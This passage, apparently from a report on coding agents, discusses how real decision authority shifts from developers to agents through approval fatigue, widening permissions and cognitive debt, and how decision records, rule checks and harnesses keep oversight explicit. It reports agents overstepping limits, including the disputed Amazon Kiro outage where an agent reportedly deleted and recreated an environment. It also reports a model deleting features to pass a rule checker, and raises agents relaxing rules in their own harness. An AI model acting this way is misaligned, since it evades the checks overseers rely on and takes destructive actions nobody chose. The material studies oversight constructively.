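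Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, so applying their model to AI is an interpretation. Gans (2017) tried this in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, sketching how real authority could pass to machines if human judgement gets worse as people monitor more situations. But coding agents differ from human subordinates in ways that affect the result.

A human subordinate may prefer a project for its perks or career benefits, while a coding agent's choice is more likely to differ from the shop's because of habits from training or missing facts. Human subordinates also work harder when they expect the boss to leave their proposals alone, so in the model a less attentive boss gets more initiative. A coding agent has no obvious reason to work harder when nobody is checking, so a shop that checks less saves time but may not get the extra effort.

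Inattention is also more dangerous with coding agents than in the model, because the model's uninformed subordinates admit that they don't know and recommend doing nothing, whereas coding agents often guess. With E at 0.2 and e at 0.9, neither side is informed in 8% of cases. In the model, nothing happens in those cases, but in the shop an agent may write the code anyway and a developer may merge it.

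The right to overrule also loses value over time. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who lets work start without permission and can stop it later. Such a boss steps in only when the mistake does more harm than reversing it would. In the earlier example, changing the identifier format took ten minutes before launch and 200 hours afterwards. If a better format is worth 50 hours of work to the shop, a developer who spots the problem before launch should fix it, but one who spots it a year later should leave it alone, despite still having the formal authority to change it.

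### What a capable AI does to people's effort

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to a workplace with an AI. The employer has an AI that identifies the best project with probability E at no extra effort, while the subordinate is a human employee who has to work to find out what the projects are worth. They study how hard the employee will try.

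The employee tries less as the AI gets better, which Athey and colleagues call the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". In the simplest version of their model, if the AI has the final say, the employee's effort is 1 − E, where E is how good the AI is. When E rises from 0.5 to 0.9, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

Giving the employee the final say only partly helps. Effort is then 1 − βE, where β is the share of the employee's own best result that the AI's choice would deliver. If β is 0.8, the same improvement in the AI reduces effort from 0.6 to 0.28, because the AI's suggestion is a good fallback. On this account, requiring a person to make the final decision doesn't ensure that the person knows much about the decision.

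An imperfect AI can even make results worse than having no AI. If the employer and employee want exactly the same thing, the expected result in this version is E + (1 − E)². That equals 1 with no AI, 0.75 with an AI that is right half the time, and 1 again with a perfect AI. The example probably overstates how well people do without AI, since it assumes that an employee working alone would always find the best project. Athey and colleagues also have no data on real workplaces. Still, their model gives a reason to expect people to pay less attention before an AI is good enough to work without their attention.

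### Choices that nobody sees as choices

The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model receives a proposal, but an agent can take control of a decision without proposing anything if nobody notices that there is a choice. This happened when the agent skipped the receipts for guests. In the earlier tests of underspecified tasks, agents rarely asked questions and broke limits that nobody had stated, which suggests that this is common.

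A milder version happens when people choose from too short a list. A participant in the EuroPLoP discussion worried that architects would accept an AI's working solution without exploring the problem, and so be "blind to X percent of the solution space". According to van Heesch and colleagues, the participant thought such an architect would still submit a proper solution, but would be "just not brilliant anymore". Suppose the shop's order page is slow, and an agent offers two kinds of cache. The developer compares them carefully and picks one, without considering whether to show 50 orders at a time instead of 5,000, which might have made a cache unnecessary.

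Agents make some choices visible by offering options. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed why Claude Code stopped working on its own. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People who are offered a choice know they are making a decision, but the agent has still chosen which options to list.

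### Approval without examination

People can also see a decision, approve it and learn almost nothing about it. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, asking separately about code review and action approval (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

About half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these 105 people, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the less careful reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading passwords and other sensitive files was the action developers were least likely to approve without close review (21% often did so), and access to the internet and connected tools was the one they were most likely to approve that way (36%).

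Quickly approving a familiar, harmless action can be reasonable, and the survey didn't test whether the approvals were mistakes. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tested this. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

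The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also published the result to justify having a classifier approve actions by default, so it has an interest in showing that people are bad at approving them. But the decline within a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", where people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention.

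Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often bosses overrule their subordinates. By that measure, people keep far more control over plans than over individual steps. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were asked to approve but only 3% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so the 3% rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The 39% rate suggests that many people examine a proposal when it is about the design and is still easy to change.

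Finished code seems to get less attention than plans. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool. In it, 96% said they didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before saving it to the project. So people can distrust an agent and still let it decide when they don't have time to check what it has done.

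### Autonomy extended step by step

Permissions tend to grow through small changes that each make sense. A developer who is tired of approving the test command tells the agent not to ask about it again. A month later, the developer does the same for Python scripts. Since a script can delete files or contact other computers, the second permission covers almost anything, though it may feel no bigger than the first.

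By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

The earlier autonomy study, published in February 2026, found a similar change as individual users gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so users had to change a setting to approve everything automatically. The longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Their length rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic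 thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks were probably part of the reason.

But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy in which people keep control by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than by approving each step.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they had asked for (51%). Many of these interventions must have concerned design.

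However, some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals. A new user who dislikes a step can refuse it at the prompt, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. The study also compared accounts of different ages, so cautious people who gave up on the product early would be missing from the experienced group. People can interrupt only when they notice a problem. A developer watching the screen may stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong page, but won't stop it from storing times without a time zone if the code looks normal.

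People who give agents more freedom don't seem to make up for it by adding checks. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and compared the autonomy they granted in 11 activities with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. More autonomy went with less scrutiny in 48 of the 77 combinations, and it didn't go with more use of safeguards in any of the comparisons. The survey can't show whether the greater autonomy or the reduced scrutiny came first.

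### Cognitive debt

Cognitive debt is the growing gap between what a system does and what its team understands of it. The name comes from technical debt, the future work that a team creates by taking shortcuts in its code. Cognitive debt differs from losing a skill, because an engineer can be as good at design as ever and still not know how this system works.

Van Heesch and colleagues identify three ways cognitive debt builds up, based on the EuroPLoP discussion. People accept decisions without fully understanding the reasons, especially when a decision looks plausible and any damage seems limited. They engage with other decisions too briefly to remember them. And when agents ask for confirmation often, people fall into "fly-by approval", agreeing without thinking, as they do with cookie banners.

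The second of these can affect even careful developers. A developer who spends two days designing the order tables will probably remember next year why cancelled orders stay in them, while one who spends four minutes reading an agent's good explanation and agrees may have forgotten, even though both made an informed decision.

Cognitive debt also makes later decisions harder to examine. Suppose the shop's program has 50 parts, and the developers understand 40 of them, or 80%. Agents add ten parts a month, and the developers learn to understand two of them. After a year the developers understand 64 parts, but the program has 170, so their share has fallen to 38%. If that share is also their chance of being informed about the next decision, then with e at 0.9 the agent's real authority has risen from 18% to 56%. The developers might not notice, because the number of parts they understand has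 grown all year.

The EuroPLoP account is the organisers' interpretation of a discussion, and nobody there measured how much anyone understood. Wu and colleagues' survey supports parts of it. In the survey, 59% of developers found understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written very or extremely demanding, and 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding to handle were also somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand. Keeping careful records and asking an agent questions could help a team regain some of its understanding, but the team has to know what it no longer understands.

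### Updates that change the defaults

A new model release can also move the boundary, even if the team changes nothing, because the same request can produce a different design. For example, newer Claude models built their own tools about twice as often as an older one.

Many developers choose their models deliberately. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task, and only 27% usually kept the tool's default. But people who pick a model for its price or ability also get its habits, which they probably didn't compare. Cost and usage limits affected how 91% of developers used agents, and 39% often reached a limit before finishing a task. If the shop's developer runs out of credit and switches to a cheaper model partway through the day, the code written after the switch may follow different assumptions from the earlier code.

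The product around the model has defaults too. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless users or their administrator had chosen otherwise. It announced the change and showed users a notice, but a user who closed the notice without reading it handed most approvals to a classifier without making a choice they would remember. This may explain some of the "amnesia" that a member of the Claude Code team described.

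The classifier checks whether actions are risky, not whether a design suits the shop. If Anthropic's tests are right, removing the prompts probably makes sessions safer, but it also removes moments when a person might have noticed what the agent was building. People rarely refused anything, so those moments probably made little difference.

### An outage at Amazon

The best-known case of an agent's own choice causing an outage is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had suffered an outage the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. According to the Reuters summary in The Standard, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the software ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder adds that the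 agent had the same permissions as its operator and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It called the event extremely limited, saying that it had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It said no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage. As TechTarget points out, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

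Both accounts could be true. A badly configured role would explain why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did that instead of making a smaller repair. If the Financial Times is right, the engineers decided to let the agent fix a problem, and the agent chose a drastic way to do it. Amazon's explanation implies that nobody meant to give the agent this much access. In that case, real authority would have passed to the agent unnoticed, though through a permission setting rather than a tired reviewer. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use.

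An incident in Amazon's retail business illustrates unexamined approval better. In March 2026, Amazon staff met to discuss several recent outages of the company's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four serious incidents in one week. Amazon said only one had involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said AI hadn't written any of the code involved, and described the cause as a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far.

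The label "user error" is fair in one sense, because the engineer had the right to decide and could have checked the advice. But if the tool supplied the content of the decision and the engineer accepted it, the tool had real authority. A company that records such cases only as user error will know who had formal authority, but not whether its staff are relying on AI advice more than they used to.

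The wording of Amazon's records was also in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI had been removed by the time of the meeting. The published accounts don't show whether the change corrected a mistake or hid a real pattern.

### Do engineers know what they are handing over?

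Many engineers would say they move the boundary knowingly. Anthropic's staff described it as a "moving target", which suggests they were watching it. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from relinquishing authority. A boss who relinquishes authority could judge a proposal but chooses to leave minor matters to subordinates, and overrules them only on important ones. Claude Code users who approve nearly every command but reject 39% of plans may be doing this.

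Wu and colleagues found, though, that the kind of work made little difference to how much autonomy developers gave AI. Differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained about 2% of the variation, while differences between developers explained about 28%. If developers were adjusting their control to the stakes, the kind of work should make a large difference. However, most of the remaining variation could come from individual developers making their own distinctions between activities, and some of those distinctions may reflect the stakes.

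Two other results are harder to explain if developers are adjusting carefully. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. And 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The second gap remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers probably know that they give agents more freedom than they used to, but there is much less evidence that they know which decisions they have handed over as a result.

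Another objection, from a EuroPLoP participant, is that people don't need to know how a component works inside if they can measure its behaviour from outside. Engineers have long relied on databases whose code they have never read. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, good containment keeps α high, because even a poor choice inside the component does little harm to the rest of the system. E can then safely be low.

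This objection is strong for components with firm boundaries and the right measurements. But someone has to choose both, and agents don't reliably respect boundaries that nothing enforces. For example, the shop's receipt count could match its order count every day for three years while the receipt program also saved every customer's name, address and purchases in a log file nobody had asked for.

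## Ways to keep the division explicit

The receipt program could save customers' names in a log file for three years because nobody had asked what it should store. A team can have its agents ask such questions before writing code, keep a record of the answers, and have a program check the code against them.

### Having the agent ask first

Coding agents seldom ask about gaps in a request unless their harness prompts them to. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes asking questions the main part of the work. Aporia runs in a code editor and uses Claude Code. The programmer types a goal, and the agent replies with yes-or-no questions, five at a time, about how the program should behave. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code.

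The answers go into a list called the Decision Bank. The programmer can edit or withdraw them, and can add decisions that the agent didn't ask about. Aporia writes tests for each entry. When the programmer is happy with the list, the agent writes the feature and runs the tests.

Kasibatla and colleagues give the example of Nikos, who is building a website for an academic conference and wants to limit who can see what about each paper. An ordinary agent gives him a long plan that includes hiding reviewers' names from authors, which is single-blind review. Double-blind review would also hide authors' names from reviewers. The plan looks sensible, so Nikos accepts it without noticing that he could have chosen between the two.

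Aporia instead asks Nikos, "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The question reminds him that he wanted double-blind review, so he answers "yes" and adds a comment saying so. The question covers only half of double-blind review, but it makes him stop and think about the choice.

Eight students and six professional engineers tested Aporia. Each spent 25 minutes adding a feature to the conference website with Aporia and 25 minutes adding another with ordinary Claude Code. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers varied the order of tools and tasks. Afterwards the participants described the rules their program enforced, without looking at it, and the researchers compared each description with the code. One participant, for example, wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could open the paper itself.

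| | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Described rules that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Described rules that the code followed | 94% | 88% |
| Rules in the code that the participant didn't mention (average) | 1.71 | 2.57 |

After accounting for task and order, Kasibatla and colleagues estimate that contradictions were 79% less likely with Aporia. The averages in the table give a smaller drop, about 61%, and both figures are based on roughly 25 contradictions in total. The bottom row is the closest to the log file problem because it counts behaviour that people left out altogether, but the difference in that row could be due to chance.

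Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with the other tool, and 13.5 times as many in answer to an agent's question. Nine said Aporia raised points they hadn't thought of, and participants overall didn't find it significantly more demanding. But one admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Eleven said they didn't always look closely at the tests either tool produced, so the tests probably helped the agent check its work more than they helped people check it.

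The people who built Aporia also ran the sessions. They chose tasks with many open decisions, so the study doesn't cover small repairs. A 25-minute task also can't show whether someone still understands the program a year later. Aporia handles only decisions about behaviour that a test can check. It could handle whether guests should get receipts, but it would have trouble with the choice between a queue and a direct email, since both normally deliver the same receipt. Three participants also found it hard to change direction partway through.

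### Written records

A team can keep decisions in view for longer with architecture decision records, which Michael Nygard proposed in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Nygard's argument, as Thomas (2024), in *Architectural Decision Records*, summarises it, is that nobody reads large documents, but changing a system without knowing the reasons behind it can be disastrous. Each record therefore covers one decision, usually on a single page. The documentation project arc42 lists its five parts, which the web shop could fill in like this:

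- **Title:** ADR 12: Keep orders after account deletion.
- **Context:** Customers expect the shop to erase their data, but the accountant needs the order totals.
- **Decision:** We blank out the name and address and keep the items, prices and dates.
- **Status:** Accepted. (Other options include "proposed" and "superseded".)
- **Consequences:** Staff can't find a deleted customer's orders by name, so returns need an order number.

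The format has no place to record who made the decision. A team that wants this information could add a line such as "The agent noticed the conflict and listed three options, and the owner chose." The line takes seconds to write and distinguishes a choice the owner made from one the owner merely didn't object to.

Decision records have become more useful with coding agents, because agents start each session with no memory of the last. Van Heesch and colleagues report that architects now use these records as a lasting memory for agents as well as for people. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that neither the code nor the tests preserve the reasoning behind a choice, yet decision records are the rarest of the standard project files in research software.

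Agents can draft the records, but people need to check them. In *GADR* (2026), an agent wrote 17 records from the transcripts of five meetings. These covered about 18 of the 23 decisions that senior developers found in the same transcripts. But it sometimes recorded a tentative idea as an accepted decision. That error is worse than a missing record, because later agents will treat the idea as settled and people will believe somebody chose it.

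Decision records also leave out most small choices, such as how one function handles errors. *Lore* (2026) proposes recording those in commit messages, the notes that developers attach to each saved change. A commit message stays attached to its change, whereas a separate document can become disconnected from it, but someone still has to look for the message.

A plan that a person approves before coding is also a record, made while changes are still easy. One EuroPLoP participant usually starts with a detailed plan, because the agent makes unwanted assumptions when given a one-line prompt. But Nikos missed the choice even though his plan was accurate. In the Aporia study, one participant realised only when filling in the survey that they had approved Claude Code's plan too casually.

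### Standing rules and whether they are true

Decision records explain particular choices, while instruction files give agents rules to follow in every session. Many of these files also describe the architecture, and if the description is wrong, an agent may act on it. Ghimire and Damian compared 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects with the projects' code.

The files were usually right about where things are. Of their 41,090 references to particular files and folders, about 5% pointed to paths that didn't exist, but many of those were examples or placeholders. Based on a sample checked by hand, an estimated 2.2% of all the references were real errors, compared with 3.5% in READMEs, the project introductions written mainly for people. When code moved and made a reference wrong, developers or their agents fixed it 61% of the time, mostly in the same commit. The remaining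 errors had lasted a median of 59 days when the study ended.

Rules about which parts of the code may use which others were less reliable. Of the 184 rules that the researchers could check, 33 (18%) were already broken when written. In 26 of those, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One project told agents not to use a certain data library in its business code, which already used it in 107 places. Another banned a library of screen components that it was "actively removing". Violations there fell from 132 to 74, so that rule described a goal the team was working towards.

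A rule like this can still steer new code, since agents in the trials described earlier nearly always obeyed a written rule even when all the existing code went against it. But it will mislead someone who reads the file to learn how the system works. Ghimire and Damian suggest marking such rules as goals and listing the known exceptions.

Their figures come from public projects, which they followed for a median of only 67 days, so more references may go stale over time. They also note mixed evidence on whether instruction files improve agents' work. One study found that the files made agents faster, while others found that they raised costs with little or no gain in success.

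### Rules that a program can check

A team can turn a rule into an automatic check that blocks any change that breaks it, rather than rely on agents to read the rule. Engineers use the term "architectural fitness function" for a check on a property of the whole system. These checks can cover page load speed, for example, but many test which parts of the code use which others. ArchUnit lets developers write such rules for Java programs as ordinary tests.

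To keep the eleven screens from having their own database queries, the shop could adopt the rule "Code in the screens folder must not use code from the order-database folder." The check reads the lines at the top of each file that name the other code the file uses, and fails if they include a forbidden name.

| Change by an agent | Does the check stop it? |
|---|---|
| A new screen uses the order-database code | Yes |
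| A new screen sends its own query through a general database tool | No, because the rule doesn't name that tool |
| An agent puts the query in a new "reports" folder | No, because the rule covers only the screens folder |
| A screen gets its orders from the order service but repeats the rule about cancelled orders | No, because it uses only permitted code |

Developers can close some of these gaps, for example by taking away the screens' database password. Others remain because a program can't easily check the rule. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences in instruction files that limited what code could use, but could turn only 176 into checks. Their checker also missed violations of 5 out of 40 rules that had seemed to hold.

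Detecting violations doesn't ensure that teams fix them. In one industrial study, teams had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later. In another, where the check ran automatically on each change, developers fixed the violations before each release.

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested how much such checks help agents. The experiment used 25 pull requests from ten open-source projects, with 31 planted defects. Many of these broke project rules, such as which layer may use which. Three Claude models tried to fix each pull request five times on their own and five times with a checker that told them where a rule was broken and what a repair should achieve. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept its feature:

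| Model | Alone | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Without the checker, Fable, the strongest model, did no better than the middle one, partly because in 44 of 125 runs it removed the new feature instead of repairing it. If an agent fixed the warehouse screen by deleting it, the code would follow the shop's rule, but the agent would have decided what the warehouse staff can see. The checker also warned about deleted files, which reduced Fable's deletions to zero. With that warning turned off, Fable deleted features in 17 runs.

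Agents can also rely on a checker too much. One defect broke four places in the code, but the checker reported only one of them. Haiku usually fixed that one and stopped, though without the checker it had repaired the whole defect every time.

Wynter's company sells the checker, and Wynter planted the defects, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other tools or projects. The comparison with free tools is still informative, because nine of them, with their standard settings, found only 8 of the 31 defects. A standard tool can't check a shop's requirement that all its orders come from one service until someone writes that rule.

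### Building the harness

Engineers increasingly treat instruction files, checks and reviews as one system. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, distinguishes the harness that comes with a coding agent from the outer one that a team builds for its own project. The outer harness contains "guides", such as instruction files, which steer the agent before it acts, and "sensors", such as ArchUnit tests, which examine what it did and help it correct mistakes. Either kind can use ordinary code, which is fast and predictable, or a language model, which is slower and less consistent but can judge vaguer qualities.

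If agents keep putting the wrong tax on receipts, for example, the developers could add the tax rule to the instruction file as a guide and write a test with a known total as a sensor. Böckeler warns that sensors don't reliably catch unnecessary features or misunderstood instructions, and that no sensor can check whether a program is correct if nobody specified what it should do.

In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a team at OpenAI that took this approach far enough to build an internal product over five months without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote about a million lines, including the tests and documentation, in roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to. The team grew from three engineers to seven, and Lopopolo estimates the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

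The engineers gave each business area the same six layers, from basic data types to screens, and allowed dependencies between layers in only one direction. Automatic checks block code that breaks these rules, and their error messages include repair instructions for the agent. Within these limits, Codex has a lot of freedom. For instance, the engineers required it to check the format of incoming data but knowingly left the method open, and it tended to pick a library called Zod.

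OpenAI sells Codex, and the report has no comparison team. The product started from an empty folder, whereas most companies have years of older code that may not fit such strict rules. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well the architecture of a system written entirely by agents will hold up over several years. The agent can now take a feature from prompt to merge and calls in a person only "when judgment is required", so the agent has to recognise when that is.

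### Who did the architecture?

At EuroPLoP, one participant argued that people who build apps by describing them to an AI skip architecture, but "whoever did the harness, did the architecture." For example, someone who asks Lovable for a web shop gets the framework that its developers made the default.

This is true of the choices that a harness fixes, but a harness leaves many others open. OpenAI's harness fixed the layers but not the use of Zod, and no rule about layers can determine what happens to a deleted customer's orders. The remark also depends on people building the harness. Codex wrote the OpenAI team's checks and the first version of its instruction file, though the engineers chose what to enforce. Morris expects agents to go further by recommending improvements to their own harness, some of which teams might approve automatically.

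If an agent can relax a rule that blocks its own change, people can no longer tell from the rule who is in control. The shop could let agents propose changes to the harness but require a person to approve them. The team at EuroPLoP does something similar by letting only people edit its rules.

It is also hard to tell whether a harness is good. Van Heesch and colleagues note that teams judge it by the resulting software, which may be good only because the task was easy or the model was strong. A harness can also have effects that success rates don't show. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that switching harnesses changed the amount of text the models processed by up to a factor of 40, but changed the share of tasks they passed by at most eight percentage points. Böckeler points out that if a sensor never reports anything, the code may be excellent or the sensor may be useless.

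Researchers have begun to test harnesses more directly. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models build harnesses from a specification, then ran each harness with a script in place of the language model, so that a strong model couldn't compensate for the harness's faults. The best harness, built by GPT-6 Astra, passed 53% of the 328 tests. The tests cover general functions such as permissions and memory, but not whether a team has chosen sensible rules.

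A team could use Wynter's method and plant violations of its own rules. If the shop's developers hid ten forbidden queries in test changes and the harness stopped eight, they could find out why it missed the other two, though the test would not reveal rules that nobody had thought to write.

### Eight decisions about deleting an account

If the shop's owner now asks for the button that lets customers delete their accounts, the developers can sort the decisions into three groups by how critical they are. For "human first" decisions, the agent asks and waits before writing any code that depends on the answer. For "agent with a record" decisions, it chooses and writes down what it chose and why. It settles the rest alone.

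| Decision | Uncertainty | Cost of change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to keep of past orders | High, because it depends on tax rules and the accountant | Very high, because erased data is gone | Human first |
| Whether the courier and newsletter service must erase their copies | High, because it depends on contracts | High, because other companies are involved | Human first |
| How customers prove who they are before deleting | Medium | Low, but a mistake could let strangers delete accounts | Human first |
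| How many days to wait before erasing anything | Medium | Low, if the first choice is a long wait | Agent with a record |
| Whether the page erases the data itself or puts the job in a queue | Low | Medium | Agent with a record |
| Whether a former customer can sign up again with the same address | Medium | Low | Agent with a record |
| How to word the confirmation message | Low | Low | Agent alone |
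| What to call the function that erases an account | Low | Low | Agent alone |

The identity check is in the top group because of the harm a mistake could do before anyone noticed it. Developers could change the check in an hour, so it would be in a lower group if only the effort of changing it mattered. A design can also lower a decision's criticality. If the agent starts with a 14-day waiting period, customers who change their minds can get their accounts back, and the owner can shorten the wait later.

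The table also misses a decision about the receipt program's log, which still holds the names of customers who have deleted their accounts. The developers could add a general rule that an agent must ask about anything that stores or erases personal data, but an agent that doesn't know about the log won't ask about it. A test of the outcome is more likely to catch the problem. It could create a customer with an unusual name, place an order, delete the account, let the waiting period run out and search every database table and log file for the name.

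### When to reopen the allocation

Changes in the shop or its tools can make the table wrong, so the developers should decide in advance what would make them look at it again:

- **A new model version.** The new model may prefer a different design. The developers could have it build the feature again from the same request and compare its recorded choices with the old ones.
- **New permissions or defaults.** An agent that gains access to the live database can erase real customers' data, not just write code that does so.
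- **The launch.** Before it, the shop has only test accounts to lose, and a wrong choice takes minutes to fix.
- **A change in the business.** Selling in a second country may bring different rules about what the shop must keep.
- **An unpleasant surprise.** If the owner overturns a recorded choice, or a customer complains about one that nobody recorded, similar decisions should probably move up a group.
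- **A long run of agreement.** If the owner has accepted the agent's suggestion 30 times in a row, the agent may be ready to decide alone, or the owner may have stopped reading. Looking closely at a few old answers would help to tell which.

Decisions can move from the owner to the agent or back. If the agent's suggestions about identity checks prove sound, the owner might let the agent make those decisions, and would then know when and why the agent took them over.

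### What this costs

In a hypothetical case, the owner needs 15 minutes in total to answer the three "human first" questions and two minutes to read each of the three records, so the interruptions take 21 minutes per feature. At 40 such features a week, they take 14 hours. A busy owner could save four of those hours by not reading the records, and nothing would visibly go wrong at first.

Records may go unread even when a team keeps them. The first record in the British government website team's collection, *Record architecture decisions* (2017), adopts Nygard's method, and the page now carries a warning that it may be out of date. Participants in the Aporia study rated the Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the tests only 3.3. Kasibatla and colleagues think this is because people could take in the Decision Bank's list at a glance. For the shop, a one-line entry for each decision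 may therefore be more useful than a carefully written page.

Automatic checks cost money as well. In Wynter's experiment, the checker nearly tripled Sonnet's average cost per change, to $0.17, and nearly doubled Fable's, to $1.73. Both sums are small next to the cost of an hour of a developer's time. Sonnet with the checker repaired twice as many pull requests as Fable alone, for about a fifth of the price. Writing and maintaining the rules probably costs more than running them.

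Outdated rules are harder to deal with. Lopopolo's team first tried one large instruction file, which became "a graveyard of stale rules" that agents couldn't tell from current ones. The team replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to other documents, and an agent regularly checks for text that no longer matches the code. Engineers also used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code, until they handed most of that work to agents.

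An agent can detect that a folder has moved, but it can't always tell whether a rule still serves a purpose. Anyone who wants to delete the shop's ban on direct database queries needs to know why it is there. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular GitHub projects in which 74% of the instructions to agents included no reason.
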